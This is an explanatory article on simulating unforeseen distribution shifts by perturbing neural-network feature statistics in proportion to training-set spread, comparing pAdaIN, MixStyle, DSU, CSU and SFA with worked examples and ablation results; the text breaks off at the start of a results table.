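# Simulating unforeseen distribution shifts from training-set statistics: what such augmentation can and cannot cover

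## What is an unforeseen shift, and how could training data stand in for one?

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Developers can foresee some shifts. For example, a company that trains a car's vision system in summer knows that winter will come and can film snow. An *unforeseen shift* is one that nobody listed, sampled or designed for at training time.

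The COVID-19 pandemic was an unforeseen shift for the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that many US hospitals used to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's developers could not have included COVID-19 patients in its training data. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses were reporting too many alerts. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, although according to the same study, even accurate alerts become disruptive when a hospital is stretched.

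One family of methods is meant to prepare a model for such cases without predicting them. These methods add random noise to the model's internal representations during training, with the amount set by how much those representations already vary across the training set. Whether this can help depends first on what the shift changes.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the input, such as an image or a patient's record, and Y for the label that the model has to predict. The training data come from a joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each pairing of input and label, which factors in two ways:

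P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(X | Y) is the probability of an input given the label. Distribution shifts are usually classified by which factor of the joint distribution changes, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) summarizes this classification.

- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. A vision model that learned from daytime images goes to work at night, to take the example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).
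- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. During an outbreak more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia causes the same symptoms as before.
- *Concept shift*: P(Y | X) itself changes. The same symptoms point to one disease in one population and to a different disease in another.

Label shift can change the right prediction for a patient even when the disease causes the same symptoms as before. Suppose that 80% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has about a 7% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share to 10%, that chance rises to 47%. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Concept shift is perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because it changes P(Y | X), which a supervised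 model is trained to estimate.

### A classifier that has never seen a sketch

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, the standard test bed for this subject. PACS has 9,991 images of seven things (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people) in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Suppose someone trains a classifier on the photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tests it on the sketches.

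Each style is a *domain*, a set of data collected under one condition. *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), formally defines a domain as a joint distribution over inputs and labels. The three styles used for training are the *source domains*, and the sketches are the *target domain*. Statisticians tend to call a domain an *environment*.

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It adjusts the model until the average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong answers, is as small as possible over the training examples. Sketches play no part in that average. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution in use, and R the expected loss of a model f under one or the other. Then, trivially,

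R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

Classical learning theory bounds the difference between the average loss on a finite training sample and R_P(f). It does not bound the bracketed term, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and that term could be large for the sketches. This is an extreme covariate shift. P(Y | X) stays the same, since a drawing of a dog still deserves the label "dog", but the training data contain nothing that looks like a pencil drawing. Two classifiers could agree on every photograph, painting and cartoon and disagree on every sketch. Low loss on P implies low loss on Q only if the two distributions are related in some way, and every method in this area amounts to a guess about that relation.

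In *domain adaptation*, the developer has some data from the target domain during training, usually without labels, and can fit the model to it. In *domain generalization*, the developer has no target data and must use only the source domains to train a model that does well on the target. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes domain generalization as the best approximation to real prediction problems, because real problems are bound to bring discrepancies that nobody foresaw.

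Often no target data is available. Domain generalization began in 2011 with an attempt to automate the sorting of cells in patients' blood samples, where data differ from patient to patient and a clinic can't collect samples from future patients in advance. The survey by Zhou and colleagues gives road scenes as another example, since no one can film every street in every kind of weather. It also distinguishes training on several source domains from training on only one. A method trained on both photographs and cartoons can use the differences between the two, while a method trained only on photographs has just the differences among them.

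PACS is an imperfect stand-in for an unforeseen shift. The sketches are new to the classifier, but the researchers who design and tune the methods have known about them since 2017.

### Representations and their statistics

An image enters a neural network as an array of pixel values, and each layer turns the array it receives into a new one. The array a layer computes is the input's *representation* at that layer. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a representation is a stack of grids called *channels*. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a vertical edge or a patch of orange, might appear at each position in the image. The first group of layers in ResNet-18, a small, widely used convolutional network, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 channels of 56 by 56 positions, or 200,704 numbers in total.

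*Feature statistics* reduce each channel to two numbers, its mean and standard deviation over all positions. The photograph is now represented by 64 means and 64 standard deviations. These numbers don't record where anything is, but they measure how much orange the picture contains and how unevenly it is spread. That is a good deal of the information needed to tell a watercolour from a photograph, but much less than is needed to find the dog.

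Researchers already knew that these numbers carry style, because programs had used them to repaint a photograph in the manner of a chosen painting. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) does this by replacing the photograph's feature statistics with the painting's, which changes the brushwork but keeps the subject recognizable. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to domains. They reasoned that a photograph and a cartoon of a dog differ mostly in style, so the difference between the domains should sit largely in the feature statistics of the early layers. If that is right, a developer who changes those statistics gets something like a picture from a new domain, without anyone having to draw it. Their method blends the statistics of two training images.

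The *training spread* is the variance or covariance, across training examples, of the representations or of their feature statistics. It differs from the standard deviation included in the feature statistics, which is computed over the positions of a single image. If the "orange" channel has a mean near 0.2 for every training image, the training spread of that mean is tiny, even if the orange is patchy within each image. A *spread-scaled perturbation* is random noise added to a representation in proportion to the training spread.

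### The bet

All such perturbations assume that the ways in which training data already vary indicate how future data will vary. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022) made this assumption explicit in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, which introduced a method called DSU. They observe that a test domain may shift the feature statistics in any direction and by any amount, and because the domain is unknown, there is no obvious way to choose a suitable range of noise. DSU therefore estimates the range from each batch of training images. The more a channel's mean varies from image to image, the more noise the channel gets. Their support for this is indirect. They cite work on image generators in which the directions of largest variance tended to match meaningful changes in the picture, and they infer that a channel's variance gives some indication of how far it might shift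 in future.

A recent method for agents trained by reward to act on visual input relies on the same assumption. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) find the few directions along which an agent's representations vary most during training and add noise along them, scaled to the variance in each.

There are really three wagers in this, and a method can win one and lose another.

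Every shift moves the data in some direction in representation space, its *shift direction*, and the noise prepares the model only for the directions in which it pushes. Going from photographs to cartoons in the training set already removes texture and hardens outlines. A sketch may continue that change, in which case the noise points roughly the right way. But a channel might respond to thin strokes on blank paper and stay near zero for every photograph, painting and cartoon. Its training spread, and therefore its noise, would be close to zero, so the first sketch would move it outside the range the classifier was trained on. Zelezetsky and colleagues similarly distinguish shifts that stay within the directions that dominated training from shifts that open up new ones, and they regard the new directions as a limitation of the representation itself.

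Their set-up also shows how strong an assumption the method can require. In the simple platform game they built for diagnosis, the training images vary in the agent's position and the layout of the level, while the background and the agent's appearance never change. The test images vary only in appearance, with new backgrounds, lookalike distractors and a different-looking agent. The method therefore relies on these visual changes moving the representation in the same directions as changes in position and layout did during training. That might well be true of a given network, but it would need to be checked.

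The training data also doesn't determine the *size* of the shift. Even if the direction is right, a sketch might lie just outside the range of the cartoons or far beyond it. The training spread provides a unit of length, but the developer has to choose the number of units or accept a default. With a single source domain, that unit reflects only differences within the domain, and photographs may differ from one another far less than any of them differs from a sketch.

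The last assumption is that the *label stays the same*. When a method perturbs the representation of a dog, it still trains the classifier to answer "dog", which assumes that the coming shift is a covariate shift. This is hard to fault for PACS because, as Li and colleagues remark in presenting the dataset, a dog is a dog however it is depicted. For an agent playing a game, the equivalent assumption is that the rules and rewards stay the same, and so does the best move. Such noise doesn't address label shift, because it leaves the proportions of dogs and guitars in the training set unchanged. Under concept shift it could do harm by training the model to keep giving an answer that has become wrong. Another problem is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in training for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. If most of the training dogs stand on grass, a classifier can do well by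 recognizing grass, and noise that leaves the grass recognizable won't prevent this.

Training images vary in style, since some are photographs and some are cartoons, but also in content, since some show elephants and some show guitars. The spread of their statistics mixes the two, so noise in proportion to that spread may blur the differences between classes that the model needs. This is one reason MixStyle is applied to the early layers. Zhou and colleagues found that, in a ResNet, the first three groups of layers held domain information and the last held label information. The platform-game method doesn't require task information and scenery to lie along separate directions, so it may well perturb both.

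### Two other ways to place the bet

People can also design the variation by hand. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) distorts training images with operations from a fixed list, such as rotating an image or reducing its number of colour levels. It makes three distorted versions of each image, applying one to three operations in a row for each, and blends them with the original to keep the picture recognizable. Domain randomization, a more elaborate version used in robotics, trains a model in a simulator whose scenery keeps changing. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) randomizes features including the textures of the table, floor and robot, the position of the camera, the number of lights, and the number and shape of stray objects on the table. The hope is that the real world will fall within the randomized range.

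In this approach, a person decides which distortions to include, how strong to make them, and whether they preserve the label, for example that a tilted dog is still a dog. That last judgement is usually safer than one based on a variance. But the list includes only distortions its designer thought of. In practice, designers also revise it after seeing how the model performs in the real world, as *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) describes, and a shift that has guided the design is no longer unforeseen.

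The other alternative is to guard against the worst case. Distributionally robust optimization takes a set of possible distributions and finds the decision that does best under the least favourable of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field. The set is often a neighbourhood of the training data with an adjustable radius, and a radius of zero gives ordinary training. Such a set is a *robustness set*, meaning the test distributions against which a method guarantees its worst-case error.

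*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to unseen domains. The procedure alters each training image to increase the model's loss as much as possible, subject to a penalty for the distance moved, then adds the altered images to the training set and repeats. Volpi and colleagues measure distance in the representation at the network's last hidden layer, because they take closeness there to indicate similar content. They set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the method assumes that altering an image leaves its label unchanged. The radius, which limits how far the altered data can move from the training data, remains a guess. Volpi and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the shift is unknown beforehand, so they train several models with different radii and use the most confident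 one for each test image.

The method of Volpi and colleagues chooses the direction of a change from the model's current weaknesses, whereas spread-scaled noise takes it from the data. The two methods also differ in how far they move a training example in each direction. Volpi and colleagues use a distance that treats all directions equally, so their penalty allows as large a change in a direction where the training images hardly vary as in one that separates every photograph from every cartoon. Noise scaled to the training spread makes large changes in the second direction and very small ones in the first.

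## How are perturbations scaled to the training spread computed?

Most of these methods use the same formula, borrowed from style transfer, to change an image's feature statistics partway through a network. Early versions take the new statistics from another training image, while later ones draw them at random, within a range set by the training spread.

One small example will do for nearly all of them. Networks train on *batches*, groups of examples that they process together. Suppose a batch contains two photographs and two cartoons, and one channel of some layer has these statistics:

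| Image | Style | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | photograph | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | cartoon | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | photograph | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | cartoon | 1.2 | 0.6 |

At one position in image 1, the channel has the value 1.5. Each method turns that 1.5 into a different number.

### Replacing a channel's statistics

The shared formula is *adaptive instance normalization*, or AdaIN, which Huang and Belongie devised in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. For one channel of an image x, with H × W positions, the feature statistics are

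μ(x) = (1/HW) Σ x_hw

σ(x) = √[ (1/HW) Σ (x_hw − μ(x))² ]

where both sums run over all positions. Given a second image y, AdaIN computes

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

The fraction gives the channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which keeps the pattern of high and low values but removes their overall level and contrast. Multiplying by σ(y) and adding μ(y) then gives the channel the contrast and level of the other image. In the example, 1.5 is one standard deviation above image 1's mean, so it becomes 0.7 × 1 + 1.4 = 2.1, which is one standard deviation above image 2's mean.

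Huang and Belongie explain the effect with the example of a channel that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high mean in that channel, and a photograph given the same mean takes on the strokes.

The change is milder than full style transfer, which matters because the method must not change the label. In *Permuted AdaIN*, Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020) swapped statistics inside an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The rebuilt image took on the other image's colours and general appearance but kept its own fine detail. An older style-transfer method, run for comparison, gave a cat the texture of elephant skin. These are a few hand-picked pictures, but they show that the two numbers carry colour and general appearance.

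The next four methods all apply the same step,

x′ = γ · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

and differ only in how they choose the new mean β and the new standard deviation γ.

### Borrowing from another image

Nuriel and colleagues' method, pAdaIN, shuffles the batch at random and gives each image the statistics of the image that lands in its place. If image 1 is paired with image 2, then β = 1.4, γ = 0.7, and the value 1.5 becomes 2.1, as above. Image 1 keeps its label. A classifier that relied on overall brightness or colour would get misleading evidence, so training pushes it towards other cues.

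The swap happens after every convolution, just before *batch normalization*, a standard layer that rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. This layer doesn't undo the swap, because shuffling statistics between images leaves the batch-wide mean and standard deviation unchanged, and the layer rescales every image in the same way. So if image 1 enters the layer with image 2's statistics, it leaves with the statistics image 2 would have had without the swap.

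Each layer performs the swap with a probability p of only 0.01. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, has 53 convolutions, so about 41% of training passes include at least one swap. (The formula that Nuriel and colleagues print assigns p to leaving the batch alone, which would mean swapping 99% of the time. Their abstract and their experiments make it clear that p is the chance of a swap.)

MixStyle blends two images' statistics instead of swapping them:

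β = λ μ(x) + (1 − λ) μ(y)

γ = λ σ(x) + (1 − λ) σ(y)

With λ = 0.5 and image 2 as the partner, the 1.5 becomes 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. The weight λ is drawn at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) recommends α = 0.1. At that setting, about four draws in five fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so MixStyle usually leaves an image nearly unchanged or replaces its statistics almost completely with the partner's, and rarely blends the two evenly.

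Both methods restrict the *gradients*, the values used to adjust each weight during training. pAdaIN treats the borrowed statistics as constants. Otherwise, an error on image 1 would change how the network processes image 2. MixStyle blocks gradients through all the statistics, because Zhou and colleagues were concerned that the network would otherwise learn to cancel the augmentation.

Both methods depend on the training spread, but neither measures it. If the images in a batch have similar statistics, a swap or a blend changes them only slightly. Neither method can give this channel a mean below 0.8 or above 1.4.

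### DSU, worked by hand

DSU needs no partner image. For each channel it goes through four steps.

1. Compute the mean μ_b and standard deviation σ_b of every image b in a batch of B images.
2. Measure the training spread across the batch, where μ̄ and σ̄ are the batch averages: s_μ² = (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ̄)² and s_σ² = (1/B) Σ (σ_b − σ̄)².
3. For each image, draw two random numbers, ε_μ and ε_σ, from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Set β = μ_b + ε_μ s_μ and γ = σ_b + ε_σ s_σ.
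4. Apply x′ = γ · (x − μ_b) / σ_b + β.

In the example the means average 1.1 and differ from it by −0.1, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. The squares of those differences add up to 0.20, so s_μ² = 0.20 / 4 = 0.05 and s_μ ≈ 0.2236. The standard deviations average 0.55 and the differences are half as large, so s_σ ≈ 0.1118. Suppose the draws for image 1 are ε_μ = +1.5 and ε_σ = −1. Then

β = 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.2236 ≈ 1.335

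γ = 0.5 − 1 × 0.1118 ≈ 0.388

x′ = 0.388 × (1.5 − 1.0) / 0.5 + 1.335 ≈ 1.72

A position with a channel value of 0.5 would change to about 0.95. The channel is now stronger and more even overall, but its positions keep the same ranking by value.

If all four images had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, every difference from the average would be zero, so s_μ = s_σ = 0. Then β = 1.0 + 1.5 × 0 = 1.0 and γ = 0.5, and the input value of 1.5 is unchanged whatever the draws. A channel whose statistics are constant across the batch gets no noise, and swapping and blending would not change it either.

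The spread is estimated from each batch, so it varies between batches. Li and colleagues use 64 images per batch on PACS, and with that many the estimate would typically be off by about 9% if the statistics followed a bell curve. Some programs divide by B − 1 instead of B in step 2. This would raise s_μ from 0.224 to 0.258 in the example, but with 64 images it changes the result by less than 1%.

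### Channels that move together

In all four images, the standard deviation is exactly half the mean. Swapping or blending preserves that ratio. DSU draws the two numbers independently, so it has produced a mean of 1.335 with a standard deviation of 0.388, a combination unlike anything in the batch. It also draws independently across channels, so even if two channels always rise and fall together in the training data, DSU will sometimes raise one and lower the other.

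Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization with Correlated Style Uncertainty*, passed 1,792 PACS images through the first half of a ResNet-18 and compared the statistics of the resulting 128 channels. Many channels were strongly correlated, and a handful of directions accounted for most of the variance. They concluded that arbitrary combinations of statistics might harm training.

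Their own method, CSU, therefore replaces DSU's list of separate spreads with a full covariance matrix, which also records how each pair of channels varies together. It splits the matrix into *eigenvectors*, directions in which the channels vary jointly, and *eigenvalues*, the variance along each. Writing Q for the matrix of eigenvectors and Λ for the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, the covariance is Q Λ Qᵀ. CSU turns a row of independent Gaussian draws ε into correlated noise by computing

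ε̂ = ε Q Λ^(1/2) Qᵀ

The resulting noise has the same covariance as the batch, so a direction with almost no variance gets almost no noise, even if every channel involved varies a lot on its own. The agents' method of Zelezetsky and colleagues similarly keeps only the few directions with the largest variance.

A full covariance is harder to estimate. A batch of 64 images can vary in at most 63 independent directions, so in a layer of 128 channels CSU leaves more than half of the directions without noise in any one step. Some of those gaps reflect real regularities, but others exist only because the batch is small. DSU's cruder noise reaches every direction in which at least one channel varies, including many in which the training images never varied. CSU still draws the noise for the means independently of the noise for the standard deviations, so it would break the one-half ratio in the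 example just as DSU does.

### Why a large spread might be meaningful

DSU's rationale rests on the studies of image generators described in the previous section. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) expand on it in a follow-up, *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization*. They suggest that a channel with a large spread may be "rich in semantics" and more likely to change between domains. Noise scaled to that spread should then imitate a plausible new domain without harming training.

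A direction can be meaningful without preserving the label. It might turn a photograph into a watercolour, which keeps the label, or a dog into a horse, which changes it. The generator studies don't establish that changes along large-variance directions preserve the label.

The same paper also gives an account of what the noise does to training, and a one-channel case is enough to see it. Suppose a model predicts a number y from a channel's mean m, as wm + b, and training minimizes the squared error. With DSU's noise on the mean, the expected error is

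E[(w(m + ε s_μ) + b − y)²] = (wm + b − y)² + w² s_μ²

The cross term disappears because ε averages zero. The expected loss is then the ordinary error plus a penalty that grows with the weight on the channel and with the channel's spread. For the channel in the example, s_μ² = 0.05, so a weight of 2 would add 0.2 to the expected loss. A channel with constant statistics adds no penalty. For a linear model on top of a network layer, Li and colleagues prove a more general version, with a second term for the noise on the standard deviation.

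A network can reduce this penalty by relying less on high-spread channels or by learning channels that vary less across the training images. Either change helps if the spread comes mostly from style. But the spread also reflects content, so the penalty also applies to channels that vary because they distinguish classes, such as dogs from guitars.

### Stochastic Feature Augmentation and the class

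*A Simple Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces Stochastic Feature Augmentation (SFA), a method designed around this problem. SFA perturbs the representation z instead of its feature statistics, usually at the penultimate layer, just before classification.

The simple version, SFA-S, ignores the training data. It multiplies each number in the representation by a random factor and adds a random offset:

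z′ = a ⊙ z + b, with a ~ N(1, σ₁I) and b ~ N(0, σ₂I)

Here ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, N(m, V) is a Gaussian with mean m and covariance V, and I is the identity matrix, so each entry gets an independent draw. The default is σ₁ = σ₂ = 1. An offset of that size may be huge for one feature and trivial for another. SFA-S is useful mainly as a control for measuring what random noise achieves without any information about the spread.

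The adaptive version, SFA-A, adds a third term:

z′ = a ⊙ z + b + ξ, with ξ ~ N(0, Σ_c)

Σ_c is the covariance of the representations of class c alone, so a dog gets noise in the directions in which dogs vary. Suppose dogs average 0 on some feature and guitars average 4, each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two classes are equally common. The variance across both classes together is 0.5² + 2² = 4.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.06. Noise of that size would push a typical dog past the midpoint, onto the guitars' side, about one time in six. The example would still be labeled "dog", so the augmentation would in effect add wrong labels. With the within-class standard deviation of 0.5, crossing the midpoint takes a draw of four standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000.

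The dogs in the training set come from photographs, paintings and cartoons, so their covariance still includes the differences between domains. Li and colleagues want to imitate these differences, and this lets them do so without domain labels. The covariance also includes variation in breed, posture and background. Perturbing a dog in a direction in which dogs vary a lot could still move it towards the horses, so conditioning on the class makes a changed label less likely but doesn't rule it out.

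A covariance for each class needs more data than one batch provides. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a batch has 42 images, or about four per digit. SFA-A therefore collects several batches (8 for the digits, 12 for PACS) before each update, then mixes the new estimate with the old:

Σ_c ← 0.3 Σ_c + 0.7 Cov(z for class c)

Old estimates quickly lose weight in this running average. An estimate counts for 70% when it is new, 21% after one more update and about 6% after two. This is probably sensible, because the network is still learning and older covariance estimates describe features that no longer exist.

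All examples of the same class in a batch share one draw of ξ, so all the dogs, for example, move together, somewhat as they would in a new domain. The paper's formula computes the covariance from the clean representations, but its pseudocode computes it from representations that already contain the noise from a and b. With the pseudocode, even a feature that never varies in the clean representations would have a non-zero variance. In both versions, such a feature gets some noise from a and b, so only the ξ part of SFA-A is strictly scaled to the training spread.

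The training loss combines both kinds of representation:

L = L_clean + w · L_perturbed

Both parts are ordinary average losses, the first on the original representations and the second on the perturbed ones. The weight w is 1 for PACS and 3 for the digits, where training begins with 500 steps on the clean loss alone. The clean loss keeps the classifier accurate on real training examples, however large the noise is.

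### Comparing the design choices

All of these methods switch off at test time, so the network processes each image without noise. Their main training settings are as follows.

| Method | What it changes | Where the variation comes from | Layers | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pAdaIN | Channel mean and standard deviation | One other image in the batch | After every convolution | 1% chance at each |
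| MixStyle | Channel mean and standard deviation | Blend with one other image | First two or three groups of layers in a ResNet | Half the time |
| DSU | Channel mean and standard deviation | Spread over the batch, one channel at a time | Six points throughout a ResNet | 50% chance at each (10% on ImageNet) |
| SFA-S | The representation itself | Fixed noise | Penultimate layer | Every step, alongside a clean copy |
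| SFA-A | The representation itself | Fixed noise plus a full covariance for each class | Penultimate layer | Every step, alongside a clean copy |

DSU measures the spread over the whole batch. In the example, the photographs' means average 0.9 and the cartoons' average 1.3, so the variance between the two styles is 0.04. The variance within each style is 0.01, which brings the total to the 0.05 computed above. If the batch contained only the photographs, the spread would be 0.1 instead of 0.224, and DSU would add less than half as much noise.

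Fan and colleagues object to these methods for this reason, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026). Their alternative multiplies each mean and standard deviation by a random factor centred on one. The noise is then proportional to the statistic rather than to its spread, so a channel with a mean of 1.0 in every training image would still be perturbed.

When domain labels are available, MixStyle can fill half of a batch from one domain and half from another, then pair each image with one from the other domain. Zhou and colleagues found that random pairing did about as well, and they suggest this is because each domain already contains sub-domains, such as different kinds of painting.

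MixStyle fails at the end of a ResNet, where the network reduces each channel to its mean and passes those means to the classifier. If MixStyle swaps in another image's statistics there, the classifier receives exactly that image's means with the original image's label. Zhou and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy on PACS below that of ordinary training. DSU adds noise around each image's own means, which may be why Li and colleagues got their best results by applying it at all six points, including the last.

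The probabilities of adding noise look very different, but they partly compensate for differences in the number of layers. With six DSU modules, each active half the time, an average of three are active in a training pass, and one pass in 64 has no noise. SFA doesn't need a probability because each step uses every example both with and without noise.

DSU multiplies the spread by a standard Gaussian draw, so the typical perturbation is one spread, and users can't adjust this. *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Benelmostafa and Baroud, 2026) lists DSU among the methods with a fixed scale, unlike MixStyle, which has an adjustable α. Its November 2026 comparison still uses pAdaIN's successors MixStyle and DSU as baselines for a current object detector. It applies every method at the same three early layers with the same probability, so that differences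 in placement and frequency don't affect the results.

The scale factor does not have to be one. *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes a method that fits Gaussians to the statistics of a batch, rescales their variance to reach new styles, and samples from the result. The method restyles only the smooth, low-frequency part of the representation to preserve structure. CSU instead reduces its noise, multiplying it by a random number between 0 and 1 that averages one half.

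The 2023 follow-up to DSU also uses the spread at test time. Its extended method, DSU++, records the average of each statistic over the training data and allows a test image's statistic to differ from that average by up to n spreads. If the statistic is beyond that limit, the method moves it part of the way back toward the limit. For the channel above, with an average of 1.1 and a spread of 0.224, the upper limit is about 1.77 when n = 3. If a sketch has a mean of 2.5 in that channel and the method removes half of the excess, the mean becomes about 2.14.

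## How much accuracy comes from matching the observed spread?

Training with DSU could improve accuracy on a new domain for two reasons. Random noise of almost any kind can stop a network from depending on fragile details of its training images. The improvement could also come from scaling the noise to the training spread, if this puts the most noise in the channels that the new domain will shift. Only the second reason would support the idea that variation in the training data indicates what will change in future. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare DSU both with noise that ignores the training spread and with no noise.

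### DSU against ordinary training

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three of the four styles in PACS and tested it on the fourth, taking each style in turn. DSU raised the average accuracy from 79.0% to 84.1%. Most of the gain came from art paintings (74.3% to 83.6%) and sketches (68.7% to 77.6%), with less from cartoons (76.7% to 79.6%). Accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.8%.

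They suspect that pretraining explains the loss on photographs. The network starts with weights learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, so photographs are hardly an unseen domain for it. Ordinary training preserves more of that knowledge than DSU does. Similarly, on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, DSU gained 6.5 points on clip art and lost 1.1 on real-world images.

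DSU also improved segmentation, in which a network assigns a category such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. When a network trained on frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto 5 (GTA5) was tested on Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes, DSU raised its mean intersection over union (mIOU) from 37.0 to 43.1. This score divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the result over all categories. In their 2023 follow-up, Li and colleagues trained on Synthia, a different set of computer-generated streets, and the gain was only 1.5 points.

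The gain was also smaller on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs. DSU reduced the mean corruption error (the average error relative to that of AlexNet, an older network) from 76.2% to 73.4%. About a quarter of this improvement came from pixelated images, while the error on motion-blurred images rose from 76% to 77%. When Li and colleagues added DSU to APR, a stronger method that alters the images themselves, the mean error fell only from 65.0% to 64.1%.

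### Noise without the scaling

An *ablation* removes or alters one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Li and colleagues ran several ablations on DSU's noise. The versions below all change the means and standard deviations of the channels and differ only in the source of the noise.

| Noise on the feature statistics | PACS, accuracy (%) | GTA5 to Cityscapes, mIOU (%) |
|---|---|---|
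| None | 79.0 | 37.0 |
| Fixed, size 1 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| Fixed, size 0.1 | 81.2 | 39.8 |
| Fixed, size 0.01 | 79.3 | 40.1 |
| Fixed, size 0.001 | 79.1 | 38.9 |
| One shared scale for all channels | 80.2 | 39.3 |
| Uniform, within one spread | 81.9 | 41.6 |
| DSU | 84.1 | 43.1 |

Fixed noise helps by itself if its size is right. The best of the four sizes tested added 2.2 points on PACS and 3.1 on Cityscapes, which is 43% and 51% of DSU's gain. Fixed noise could probably achieve a larger share, because the sizes tested are ten times apart and a better one may lie in between, and because the same size was used at all six points in the network where DSU adds noise.

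The best noise size also differed between the two tasks, and noise of size 1 made results worse on PACS but slightly better on Cityscapes. DSU didn't need its noise size tuned. This would be an advantage even if well-tuned fixed noise did just as well, because a developer facing an unforeseen shift has no target data to tune on.

Noise of size 0.001 should barely affect training, yet the Cityscapes score in that row rose by 1.9 points. This is probably chance, unless the activations in that network are unusually small. If it is chance, other differences of about two points on Cityscapes may be too.

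The shared scale comes closest to isolating what DSU learns from the data. It gives every channel the average spread, which keeps the overall amount of noise but discards the information about which channels vary. On PACS, this lost 3.9 of DSU's 5.1 points. The loss may mean that a new style shifts the high-spread channels, but averaging also does damage by adding too much noise to low-spread channels. If a channel has a spread of 0.01 and the average is 0.2, it gets noise 20 times as large as its own variation. Fixed noise of size 0.1, which ignores the data, still beat the shared scale on PACS. So per-channel scaling may help mainly by keeping large noise out of channels that can't tolerate it, which doesn't require the training spread to predict anything about the new domain.

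The uniform version draws its noise evenly between minus one and plus one spread. Li and colleagues attribute its lower score to the missing tails, since a Gaussian has no upper limit and can produce more varied statistics. But the uniform noise has a standard deviation of only 0.58 spreads, so the comparison changes the typical size of the noise as well as its shape.

An experiment with MixStyle gives better support for the idea that the kind of variation matters. Zhou and colleagues filled each batch with images from a single PACS style, so that MixStyle could blend statistics only within that style. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points over ordinary training, against 3.3 with random pairs and 4.2 when every pair came from two different styles. The operation was the same in all three cases, and what changed was the variation available to it. (Single-style batches also change ordinary training somewhat,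 so part of the difference might come from that.)

The test-time correction in DSU++, which pulls outlying statistics back towards their training range, uses the training spread without adding noise. When Li and colleagues applied it to a network trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on PACS rose from 79.0% to 82.3%, nearly two thirds of the gain from DSU. A good part of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from channel statistics that leave their usual range.

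Li and colleagues also measured how far apart the domains lie in the network's representations, with art paintings as the target. DSU reduced the distance between the training data and the art paintings from 1.22 to 0.77, which they take as evidence that DSU makes the network more robust to new domains. But the average distance between each training style and the training set as a whole also shrank, from 1.03 to 0.59. Relative to that average, the paintings ended up slightly further away than before. The distances may all have shrunk because the network learned smaller or less variable representations, which the penalty described in the previous section would encourage.

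### SFA with and without the training spread

SFA comes from a different group, also led by a Li, and its results suggest the opposite. The group compared SFA-S, which ignores the training spread, with SFA-A, which uses each class's covariance, on PACS, Digit-DG and VLCS. Digit-DG combines four collections of digit images with different fonts, colours and backgrounds, and VLCS contains five object classes from four collections of photographs.

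| Benchmark | ERM (%) | SFA-S (%) | SFA-A (%) | Share of the gain from fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
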